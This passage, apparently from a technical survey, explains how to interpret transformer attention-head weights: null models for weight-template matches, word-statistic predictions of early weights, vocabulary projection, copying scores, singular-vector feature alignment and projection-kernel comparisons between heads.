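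These experiments used activations, but the value-output matrix U W_O W_V E has the same weakness because it contains the embeddings. If "France" and "Spain" have similar embeddings, their value columns will be similar even in a random head. The appropriate null keeps the trained E and U and randomizes only the head. The size of the random weights also matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used both the model's weights from before training and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For an average gap, only the second is a fair comparison, because training may have made all the weights larger.

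With B null scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, 20 random models are enough to get below 0.05, and 100 to get below 0.01.

Training a second model on shuffled data is a stricter test. If the shuffle keeps each word's frequency but destroys word order, the second model still learns frequencies and its weights still grow, so any extra match in the first model must come from word order. Each null score requires a full training run.

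Multiplying the trained matrix on both sides by random rotations takes less computation. This keeps the singular values, and therefore the rank and overall size, but points the patterns in random directions. For an n × n matrix, the cosine with a fixed template then averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/n, which is 0.25 for four nodes and 0.0003 for 3,000 words. With 3,000 words, a cosine of 0.01 would be higher than that of practically every rotated matrix, yet the template would account for only a ten-thousandth of the trained matrix's squared size. Passing this test with a large matrix is therefore very little indication of how good the match is.

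Finally, a match found in one trained model may not hold in others. Training with different random seeds shows whether the match depends on the starting weights, as it can when several circuits solve the same task. If each model also has its own graph, as in Nichani and colleagues' 20 runs, one can compare every model's weights with every graph and check that each model fits its own graph best.

### Choosing among heads

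Suppose a model has 12 heads and none has learned the chain. Each head has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking the true labeling first, so if the heads are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Reporting that head with its p-value of 0.042 would be misleading.

To correct for choosing the best-scoring head, one can repeat that choice in the null comparison. This means scoring all the heads for each shuffle, keeping the best score, and comparing the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles. Alternatively, one can choose the head using other evidence, such as its behavior on test sequences, before reading its weights.

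One can also score a weight-based measure over all heads instead of choosing among them. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) does this for rotary models with a measure called ρ, which is how much a head's score matrix changes with distance, relative to its size at distance zero. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head.

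I would trust the correlations more than the p-values.

The p-values are all below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could run enough shuffles to measure values that small, so they must come from a formula that treats heads as independent, but heads that share keys are not independent. Bento also acknowledges that ρ is sensitive to the row offsets that softmax ignores. ρ does not identify induction heads either. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads fall in the lowest 30% of heads by ρ, which is about 300 heads.

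### Word statistics in early weights

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) predicts entire weight matrices from a text corpus. Its model is attention-only, with one head per layer and a separate dimension for every word, so E is the identity. Each layer has a fused query-key matrix and a value matrix, and a final output matrix turns the residual stream into scores. The paper uses row vectors, so each row of the value or output matrix corresponds to a source word.

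The prediction uses three statistics:

| Statistic | Entry (i, j) is high when | Example from children's stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bigram, B | i is common and j often comes right after it | red, ball |
| Interchangeability, BᵀB | the same words tend to come before i and j | happy, sad |
| Context, Φ | j often appears somewhere before i | fish, pond |

The exact bigram entry, for a vocabulary of |V| words, is

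B_ij = P(i) P(j|i) − P(i)/|V|

where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(j|i) is how often j comes next after i. The subtraction makes each row sum to zero. The context entry averages over all positions of i and all earlier positions of j, with each column centered.

If the weights start at zero, the matrices begin to change one after another:

1. At first the heads add nothing and the model gives every word the same probability. The first step of gradient descent changes only the output matrix, by the learning rate η times B. As with the value columns in path-finding, the gradient is an actual count minus an expected one.
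2. Now that the output matrix is nonzero, changing what a head adds can change the loss. With attention still uniform, each head adds an average of the words so far, which brings in the context statistic. The value matrices become η² ΦᵀBᵀ.
3. Now that the value matrices are nonzero, it matters where the heads attend, and the query-key matrices start to change.

After s steps, the largest term in each matrix is:

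| Matrix | Leading term |
| --- | --- |
| Output | s η B |
| Value | C(s,2) η² ΦᵀBᵀ |
| Query-key | (3 C(s,4) + 2 C(s,3)) η⁴ Q |

C(s,k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of s. Im and colleagues build Q by using BᵀBΦ to score how well each earlier word predicts the actual next word. They center these scores over the earlier positions, assign them to the current word as the query, and average over the corpus. A high entry means that word j in the context helps predict what follows word i. The leading terms are the same in every layer, and small random starting weights give the same result.

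The experiment used a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model. With these settings and η = 0.005, the theorem covers only the first five of about 3,200 training steps. Even within those five steps, the theorem's error bound for the query-key matrix is larger than the leading term. The agreement is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem suggested but does not guarantee.

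| Learning rate | Point in training | Cosine with leading terms | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | all checkpoints over 100 epochs | at least 0.998 | not reported |
| 0.05 | start | not reported | 8.00 |
| 0.05 | after 30 epochs | at least 0.9 | not reported |
| 0.05 | after 100 epochs | above 0.7 | 5.35 |

Measured by learning rate times steps, the whole slow run corresponds to only the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the fast one, so its near-perfect cosines describe an early stage of training. By the end of the fast run, a cosine of 0.7 would leave about half of a matrix's squared size outside the prediction. Cosines also don't depend on scale, so they can't test the coefficients in the formulas, but measuring the error without fitting a scale would test them.

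### Frequent words and small effects

Every bigram entry is multiplied by P(i), so common words can dominate the cosine. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the text and "park" follows it 2% of the time, while "red" makes up 0.05% and "ball" follows it 10% of the time. The association between "red" and "ball" is five times as strong, but its entry is about 20 times smaller and contributes about 400 times less to the squared norm.

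Suppose frequency falls in proportion to a word's rank and all rows are otherwise equally spread out. The ten most common words out of 3,000 would then account for 94% of the squared size of B. A matrix that matched those ten rows and had zeros everywhere else would have a cosine of 0.97 with B. Frequency also enters the other two statistics, so it affects the predictions for the value and query-key matrices too.

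Reporting a separate cosine for each row would show how far the match extends to rarer words. A template computed from the same corpus in scrambled order would also be a useful comparison, because it contains only word frequencies. Im and colleagues report neither for this model. There is reason to expect frequency to contribute heavily, because *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that most of language models' initial movement toward bigram predictions comes from learning how common each word is.

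A high cosine also doesn't mean that the matched part does much. When Im and colleagues removed the leading-term component from one matrix at a time in the fast run, the loss changed as follows:

| Component removed from | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| A query-key matrix | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| A value matrix | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| The output matrix | 8.287 |

The query-key matrices fit their prediction well, but removing the predicted part hardly affects the model. This small effect agrees with the theory, in which these matrices change last and least. Removing the bigram component from the output matrix raises the model's loss above 8.01, the loss from guessing uniformly among 3,000 words.

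### From early training to the finished model

A loss of 5.35 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 210 words. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a much larger transformer on TinyStories to a loss of about 1.11, equivalent to choosing among about three words. The two models used different tokenizers, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but the three-layer model clearly still had most of its learning to do.

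Language models also move away from simple statistics after learning them. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with the probability of each word given the zero to four words before it. Agreement with the shortest contexts peaked first, then declined as agreement with longer ones grew. The pattern was nearly identical across seeds, and larger models moved further from the short-context probabilities. Nguyen found a similar pattern on TinyStories, where predictions eventually diverged from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept approaching rules that use six or seven.

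*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) dates the Pythia models' shift away from bigram (word-pair) statistics by testing them on artificial text with the right bigram frequencies but no other structure. The loss on this text reached a low between training steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. It fell again later, apparently because the models had learned to work out the text's statistics from the text itself, so the later drop isn't evidence that they returned to a stored bigram table.

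A high cosine early in training is good evidence about which associations the weights start from. The finished model may keep those associations, build on them or overwrite them, and we can only tell which by examining its own weights.

Im and colleagues tried a version of the test on Pythia-1.4B, a practical language model with many heads per layer and feed-forward layers. Its weights don't directly give a table of words, so they ran each token through the model alone and collected its vector before and after every layer. They averaged the query-key products of a layer's heads and multiplied the average by these vectors on both sides. To control for differences in architecture, they scaled each row of the predicted matrices to the same length. They then compared covariance matrices, which record how similar the rows for different tokens are, instead of the tables themselves.

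Early in training, the vectors agreed very strongly with the prediction in all layers, and the attention weights did so in all but the first. The attention weights then drifted away from the prediction, starting with the earlier layers. Heads in a middle layer diverged from one another sooner than heads in early and late layers. Predictions computed from another web corpus gave very similar results.

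The comparison ends at step 512 of 143,000, less than 0.4% of the full run. Covariances also discard information that matters for attention. Reversing the sign of every score or shuffling the keys leaves them unchanged. In the four-node chain, replacing the edges with 1→4, 2→1 and 3→2 would give the same covariances between rows, although every query would attend to the wrong node. The check supports the claim that tokens with similar predicted associations have similar rows in early Pythia weights, which is weaker than a match between individual entries.

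## Reading heads in language models: words and singular vectors

The models in the previous sections had inputs with known parts. Each column of a path-finding table belonged to a node, and each block of a disentangled transformer linked two kinds of information that its designers kept separate. A head in the middle of a language model receives the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward layers. The d × d matrices W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V determine what the head does with this sum, but their rows and columns have no particular meaning. To interpret these matrices, a researcher has to choose a basis, a set of directions that have or might have a meaning. The two most common choices are the model's vocabulary and the singular vectors of the head's matrices.

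### The vocabulary as a basis

For a first-layer head, multiplying by the embeddings gives a table of words because the head's inputs are embeddings. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, gave a reason to do the same in every layer. Take a residual-stream vector x from any layer and multiply it by the embeddings, as the model does at its output. The result, x̂ = Eᵀx, has one score for each word. (GPT-2, their main example, uses the same embeddings for input and output, so U = Eᵀ.) Now let R be a matrix that undoes this step, so that R x̂ = x. Substituting R x̂ for x gives

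head's contribution to the output scores = (Eᵀ W_O W_V R) x̂

score between x and y = x̂ᵀ (Rᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K R) ŷ

Leaving aside normalization and biases, both equations are exact, and the expressions in brackets are tables with one row and one column per word.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced R with E, which gives the two tables from the first section. This is an approximation, since E doesn't undo Eᵀ. They chose E because a researcher can read only the few highest-scoring words out of 50,000, and those words represent the whole vector poorly when R is the pseudo-inverse, the usual exact choice. They represent it better with E, at least in GPT-2 medium and similar models. So an entry of the table is exact if the head's input is a single embedding, and is otherwise a convenient summary.

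Dar and colleagues tested the idea by using the vocabulary to translate between models. They took two copies of BERT trained from different random starts, expressed the weights of both in terms of words, and found that each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other. They also moved the weights of a film-review classifier into a model that had not been trained on the task. In 30% of cases, this produced a classifier with 70% accuracy without further training. Translating through the vocabulary therefore preserves something the models share, though the low success rate suggests it also loses a lot.

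They split W_OW_V into pairs, each made of one column of W_O and the matching row of W_V, and read every pair as a list of words. But the arbitrary matrix B from the second section can mix these pairs without changing the full tables or what the head does. So if the pairs are readable, it must be because of how training happened to set the coordinates.

### Testing whether a head copies

The eigenvalue test of Elhage and colleagues checks whether a head raises the scores of the tokens it attends to, without requiring anyone to read individual words. An eigenvector of the value-output matrix is a mixture of tokens that the matrix only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the scores of that mixture. A head's copying score is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if all of them are positive or zero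 and −1 if all are negative or zero.

The calculation is easy even for a large vocabulary, because the nonzero eigenvalues of U W_O W_V E are the same as those of W_V E U W_O, which is only 64 × 64 for a head of size 64. For the three-token head in the first section, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the score is 1.

A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the head copies every token. Consider this value-output matrix, whose rows and columns already sum to zero:

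| Output | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −7 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 6, 1 and 0, so it also scores 1. But attending to token 2 lowers output 2 and raises output 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so a few strongly copied tokens can outweigh others that the head suppresses.

Elhelo and Geva used a stricter test that counts tokens one by one. In most of their models, a token counts as copied only if it has the highest score in its own value column. In Llama 3.1 8B, where they accepted any token with one of the top three scores, heads' copying scores correlated at 0.73 with what the heads produced on actual prompts. Removing the heads that scored highest for copying names cut accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads left it at 100%.

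### From single questions to whole models

Elhelo and Geva looked for 20 relations, including copying, in six language models, using the same count of top-scoring outputs as for countries and capitals. The table below shows some of the correlations between the scores, which are computed from the weights, and the heads' outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle column, the head can attend only to the word in question, while in the last column it attends as usual.

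| Relation | Attending only to the word | Attending as usual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| English to Spanish | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The method works best for relations that depend on the word alone. The drop for last letters suggests that some heads behave differently depending on context, which a table of single words can't show.

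The heads that Elhelo and Geva identified were mostly in the middle and upper layers. In the Llama models, heads that share keys and values often implemented the same or similar relations, though such heads are not independent evidence.

A list of relations can't reveal a function that nobody thought to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore also started from the heads. Simply taking the largest entries in the table would favor tokens with long embeddings, and all the entries might come from a single value column. They instead ranked tokens by how much the head lengthens their embeddings,

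length of W_OW_V e_t / length of e_t

and then took the top outputs for the highest-ranked tokens. The two selections had almost nothing in common: in GPT-2 XL, the average overlap was 1% of the entries that either one included. GPT-4o then looked for a pattern in each selection. It described 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including one that extends periods of time, from day to month and from month to year. In the middle and upper layers the share was 60 to 96%.

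Human judges found the descriptions plausible, but people and language models are both good at finding themes in short word lists. Running the same procedure on random heads would show how often it produces a description when there is nothing to describe. Elhelo and Geva did make such a comparison for the predefined relations, choosing their 15% threshold partly from the scores of randomly initialized heads.

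### Why early layers are harder to read

In the first layer, multiplying the value-output matrix by E is right because the head receives embeddings. However, U converts the head's output into words as if the model had no further layers, although many later heads and feed-forward layers will process that output. In the last layers, U is appropriate, but the head's inputs differ greatly from the embeddings. Some researchers therefore pass the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer before multiplying, which brings them closer to what later heads receive.

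A head's output end seems to matter more. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* projected the output embeddings of GPT-2 small onto the directions that each head writes to. In the middle and late layers, the closest tokens often had a theme, such as personal pronouns for one head and question and exclamation marks for another. In the early layers, the closest tokens were hard to interpret, but those heads may still write signals that only later layers can use.

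A readable list can also mislead, because the list alone doesn't show what the head does. One late head had mostly political words on its list, but the researchers found no meaningful pattern in the words it promoted across a large web corpus. Many of the contexts had nothing to do with politics, so this measurement may have missed a political function.

### Singular vectors

The vocabulary is a basis that the researcher brings to the head. Singular vectors come from the head itself. The singular value decomposition writes the query-key product as a sum:

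W_QᵀW_K = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so do v₁, v₂ and the rest. The singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. The score between a query vector x and a key vector y is then

σ₁(u₁ᵀx)(v₁ᵀy) + σ₂(u₂ᵀx)(v₂ᵀy) + …

A term is large only if x has a large component along its u and y has a large component along its v. A head of size 64 has at most 64 terms, far fewer than the number of words in the vocabulary. The singular vectors depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so the arbitrary matrix A from the second section doesn't affect them. Rotating the residual stream rotates them along with everything else.

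*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) proposed reading each pair u and v as two interacting features, where a feature is a direction that represents a property of the input. In image classifiers, many pairs made visual sense. Some linked two parts of an object, and others linked an object to its background.

Nothing in the definition of a singular vector makes this likely. The decomposition returns perpendicular directions for any matrix, including a random one, and there is no obvious reason for a model's features to be perpendicular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when features and singular vectors should coincide in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*.

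They built a small model whose features they could observe directly. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths, represented in fewer dimensions than there are features. The model is trained to recover the strengths from the token, which pushes features apart, and an attention head is trained to attend to keys that contain a certain feature when the query contains another. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair for the head to detect, the head had one large singular value, whose vectors u and v matched the query and key features, respectively. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all 20 pairs matched singular vectors, and the order of the singular values followed the strengths the task assigned to the pairs.

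The features moved during training, as did the weights. In a run with four pairs, the strongest pair's singular vector settled first. A later singular vector then shifted, and the feature it was to match abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. Features can easily become perpendicular when only one head reads them. In a language model, hundreds of heads read from the same residual stream, and the features they use can't all be at right angles.

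Franco and colleagues gave the pairs different target strengths. If two pairs had equal singular values, the decomposition would not determine their directions, because any rotation within the plane they span would be equally valid. Alignment failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, as many properties of text do, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

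When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, the strongest pairs still had their own singular vectors. The weakest shared the last singular vector, so the head could no longer distinguish between them.

### The feature and its detector

The theorem in the same paper concerns a single pair, with query feature x₁ and key feature y₁. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be all the features that can appear in the query, and define their covariance as

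G = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …

with H defined in the same way for the features that can appear in the key. The theorem says that training ends at the matrix

W_QᵀW_K = α (G⁻¹x₁)(H⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive number α. This matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Its singular vectors point along G⁻¹x₁ and H⁻¹y₁, so each is a feature multiplied by the inverse of the covariance.

Two features in two dimensions show why the inverse appears. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. Then:

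```
G      = [ 1.25   0.433 ]      G^(-1) = [  1      -0.577 ]
         [ 0.433  0.75  ]               [ -0.577   1.667 ]

G^(-1) x1 = (1, -0.577)
```

Scaled to length 1, this is u₁ = (0.866, −0.5), which lies 30 degrees from x₁. Its dot product is 0.866 with x₁ and zero with x₂. If the head read the query along x₁ itself, it would also respond to x₂ at half strength. So it has to read along a direction that x₂ doesn't affect, even though the model stores x₁ along a different one.

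Multiplying by the covariance recovers the feature: Gu₁ = (0.866, 0), which points exactly along x₁.

The closer two features are, the more this correction matters. If x₂ were 10 degrees from x₁, the singular vector would be 80 degrees from x₁. A researcher who mistook the singular vector for the feature would be almost completely wrong, even though the head would be working perfectly. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, G is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector equals the feature.

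The proof has four steps. It compares the head with a target matrix that specifies the desired attention.

1. The training loss is lowest when the head's attention equals the target attention on every input.
2. Equal attention means that the two sets of scores differ only by a constant for each query.
3. Subtracting one key's score from another's removes the constant. The head and the target must therefore agree on the difference between any two keys, for every query.
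4. The queries vary in all directions, and so do the differences between keys. The only matrix that meets all these conditions is the target itself.

The proof shows that a head trained to imitate the target has only one best solution. The inverse covariance comes from the target, which Franco and colleagues define in that form. Ideally the score would be 1 for x₁ with y₁ and 0 for every other combination of features, but no matrix can achieve that when there are more features than dimensions, so they use the matrix that comes closest in the least-squares sense. In the two-dimensional example, a matrix can achieve the ideal scores, and the inverse covariance follows without any assumption.

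For several pairs, the same least-squares argument gives a sum of such terms. Singular vectors are always perpendicular but these terms generally aren't, so each singular vector can be a blend of several detectors, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

In a real model, G is unknown because computing it requires the features. Under the theorem's assumptions, though, the covariance of the activations is proportional to G, so one could estimate G by running the model on text. This method would require some data as well as the weights.

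### Uneven features

Franco and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for features that are spread almost evenly. They measure unevenness with a number that is zero for an even spread. When this number is 10, the most crowded direction has about 11 times the average share. If it is 0.05 for both queries and keys, the theorem guarantees that the singular vectors lie within about 15 degrees of the features. The guarantee disappears well before the unevenness reaches 0.5.

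In GPT-2 small, the unevenness was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. They measured it with features that other researchers had learned from the model's activations, as stand-ins for the real ones. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for GPT-2 at these values, so the argument rests on an experiment. They fixed the features of the small model, stretched them along a random direction until the unevenness reached 50, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, and multiplying by the covariance raised it considerably.

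A cosine of 0.75 is better than chance, but by much less than it seems. The model had ten dimensions and ten singular vectors on each side, and a random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the nearest of ten perpendicular vectors. The improvement from the covariance is more convincing because the theorem predicts that specific correction.

A further experiment added rotary position encoding. The singular vectors of the plain product, which applies at distance zero, still matched the features. The head encoded features whose effect shouldn't depend on distance in the slowly rotating pairs of numbers, and a feature with a distance-dependent effect in the pair that rotated at the matching speed.

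### Evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody can list the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, and each feature lies along a singular vector, only a few terms of the sum should account for the attention.

Franco and colleagues used sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other, so the model has to name the recipient. Earlier studies had identified the heads that do this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For each of these heads, Franco and colleagues subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token, then split the difference into one contribution per singular vector pair. The subtraction removes any constant added to every score, which has no effect on the softmax output.

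In Pythia, the largest one to four contributions usually added up to at least the whole difference, and the number required fell during training. In GPT-2, tested on 128 sentences, a few contributions were also enough for most heads.

The count by itself is weak evidence because contributions can be negative. If they are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the total is 1, and the first contribution alone exceeds it. Even when 64 independent random numbers with equal spread have a positive total, the largest three or so typically add up to at least that total.

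A second measure avoids this problem by ignoring signs. It divides the square of the average absolute contribution by the average squared contribution. It equals 1 if all contributions are the same size, about 0.64 for random numbers from a normal distribution, and 1/64 if only one of 64 differs from zero. The measure fell during Pythia's training, so the attention came to depend on fewer singular vectors. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, the measure no longer fell. The concentration therefore depends on where the singular vectors point relative to the model's activations, and can't come from a few large singular values.

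In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values. A singular value measures how strongly the head responds per unit of activation along the corresponding singular vectors, but the contribution also depends on how large the tokens' activations are in those directions. A feature in a direction where activations are large needs only a small weight to produce a given score, and the inverse covariance in the theorem would shrink its weight accordingly. Whatever the explanation, keeping only the top few singular vectors, a common way to simplify a matrix, may discard the ones the head uses.

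Alignment predicts these results, but other arrangements could produce them too. Activations in language models cluster around a few common directions, and singular vectors that lined up with those directions could also give concentrated contributions. Random rotation would destroy that arrangement as well, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. Franco and colleagues did not compare any singular vector with a known feature in a real model. They cite other studies in which directions found this way were interpretable or affected the output, which is evidence that at least some singular vectors are more than common directions. The concentration results also come from heads already known to matter for one task, and not all of those heads showed strong concentration.

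### Giving the directions names

The simplest way to work out what a singular vector responds to or writes is to project it onto the vocabulary and read the resulting words. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for the value-output matrices of Pythia-6.9B, while studying heads that affect whether the model repeats a false statement or recalls the fact. One head's words were clearly about places and languages, and the head influenced the model's answers in those same categories. Another head's words were equally coherent, about food, clothing and hobbies, but it influenced answers about organizations, so a coherent list didn't reliably match what the head did. Other heads' words were much harder to interpret.

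*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe the top three singular vectors on the query, key and value sides of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. Given texts that activate a vector, the language model wrote a description, then used it to predict which other texts would activate the vector. In one head, the second query vector responded to words about festivals and the matching key vector to months, holidays and seasonal events, so the head attended from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween".

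Many descriptions scored above 0.9 for prediction, where guessing would give 0.14. Many other vectors scored zero, perhaps because they respond to something more abstract than particular words. Cho and colleagues warn that high scores do not prove the vectors are meaningful, since other researchers have used the same technique to get plausible descriptions of random directions. They point instead to a causal check, in which setting the second singular value to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

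Cho and colleagues looked only at the three largest singular values, while Franco and colleagues found that in Pythia the important ones are often among the smallest. The studies used different models and had different purposes, so they don't contradict each other, but a catalog of top singular vectors could easily miss what a head does on a given task.

Image models offer a cleaner way to name these directions. CLIP places images and text in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog is near the phrase "a dog". Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed the value-output matrices in the last four of CLIP's 24 image layers. They mapped each output direction into the shared space and compared it with the positions of phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. This method requires no images.

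Choosing the phrases closest to a singular vector gave coherent lists that captured little of the vector. A standard method that picks phrases to rebuild the vector as closely as possible captured more of it, but its lists were often incoherent. Gentile and colleagues compromised by adding a bonus for phrases that resemble those already chosen. One vector came out as "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases, another as late December, winter clothes and bare trees. The coherence of these lists isn't independent evidence, because the method rewards it. Even with 50 phrases, no method rebuilt all the vectors perfectly.

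Two other results are stronger. Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with versions rebuilt from phrases hardly reduced classification accuracy, whereas removing the layer's heads did reduce it. The phrases also helped correct a known error on the Waterbirds dataset, where birds appear against misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. Gentile and colleagues asked a language model which vectors had phrases related to backgrounds, then removed those vectors.

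| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole background-related heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background-related vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random removals shows that the benefit comes from choosing vectors by name. Removing whole heads, which an earlier method had identified by running the model on images, worked nearly as well. Other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a classification task raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

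All the vectors came from the last four layers, where a head's output undergoes little further processing. Vocabulary projection also works best for text in the late layers.

### Comparing heads instead of naming directions

Some questions about heads, such as whether a later head reads what an earlier head writes, can be answered without describing the heads in words. The earlier head can write only to the subspace spanned by the columns of its W_O, and the later head's queries depend only on the part of its input in the subspace spanned by the rows of its W_Q. The projection kernel measures the overlap between these subspaces. If the columns of P and P′ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the kernel is the sum of the squared entries of PᵀP′. If the subspaces share three perpendicular directions and are otherwise at right angles, the kernel is 3. If they are identical, it is 64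 for heads of size 64.

Elhage and colleagues had proposed the composition score, which multiplies the matrices of the two heads and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the factors. Large singular values dominate that score, while the projection kernel gives all directions in a subspace equal weight. Equal weight should be an advantage if important directions often have small singular values, as they did in Pythia's attention.

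*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* tested both measures on GPT-2 small, where earlier work on the two-person sentences had assigned functions to many of the heads. The researchers labeled some more themselves, bringing the total to 36 of the 144 heads. They then tested whether each measure's most strongly connected pairs contained labeled heads. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel did well for connections to the queries and keys of later heads, but two general measures of matrix similarity did better for connections to their values.

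The composition score was barely better than chance, and the projection kernel was only moderately better. Some heads without a label for this task may not be errors, because their strong connections may serve another task.

Random subspaces provide a chance baseline. In GPT-2 small, two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream have an average kernel of 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A value of 6 would be more than six standard deviations above chance but would represent less than one extra shared direction out of 64. Kernels also vary more between real weight matrices than between random subspaces, even for pairings with little apparent connection, so the researchers caution against using this baseline as a significance test.

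The kernel can show which heads to examine, but not what they do. One head in the fifth layer had strong connections with many earlier and later heads. The researchers had to run the model to find that this head mostly attends to its own position, where it reads from the residual stream and writes back.

### Starting from a named feature

All these methods start with the weights and look for meaning afterward. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a chosen feature, then uses data to find the part of a head's query and key space that responds to it.

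1. Collect queries that call for some value of the feature, such as "fruit".
2. For each query, take one key that has this value and one that doesn't, keeping everything else about the two keys as similar as possible.
3. Multiply each query by its matching key, entry by entry, to get a table, and average the tables. Do the same for the keys that don't match.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. Whatever doesn't depend on the feature cancels.
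5. Decompose the difference into singular vectors. The number needed to capture 99% of its squared size is the feature's rank, and the vectors span the feature's subspaces for queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues first tried this on small heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct rank of each property as long as the head had room for both. To test the subspaces, they swapped two keys' coordinates within those subspaces and left the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping both properties moved all the attention from one key to the other. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

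Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. Swapping coordinates within the five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one category to another far more than doing so in a random subspace. Some attention stayed on the original category, so these heads also use information that the method missed.

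In a second task, the model read a description of nine objects in lettered boxes and had to say which box held a particular object. The heads used the object's place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Exchanging both moved most of the attention. For any prompt, Lee and colleagues could also divide each score into parts due to order and identity, plus an unexplained remainder.

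Changing the matrix A doesn't change a table's exact rank, but it can change how many singular vectors make up 99% of the table's size, so ranks based on that count depend slightly on the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The larger limitation is that someone has to specify the feature first. In the small heads, the method found a single rank-3 subspace for a property made up of three independent yes-or-no values, which is correct for the question Lee and colleagues asked. But when they examined how the trained weights combined queries and keys, they found that the head treated the three values as separate features. When the head had too few dimensions, it mixed parts of both properties in the same directions, and the method no longer gave the correct ranks.

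## Weights between features, and large weights that do nothing

The method of Lee and colleagues works only for features that someone has thought to name. Dictionary learning produces candidate features without that step. Its usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

The directions d, often many thousands of them, are the same for every input. The strengths a vary, and a training penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token. Because so few directions are in use at a time, many come to stand for something recognizable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. Researchers use these directions as features.

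A transcoder works similarly, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. Each of its features reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the Transformer Circuits Thread, replaces a language model's feed-forward layers with transcoder features to trace how the model computes a particular answer.

Features can then replace words in the tables of the earlier sections. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one unit on another, and one computes it by multiplying the matrices between them. If one feature writes along d and a later one reads along r, the virtual weights are:

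| Connection | Virtual weight |
| --- | --- |
| Directly through the residual stream | rᵀd |
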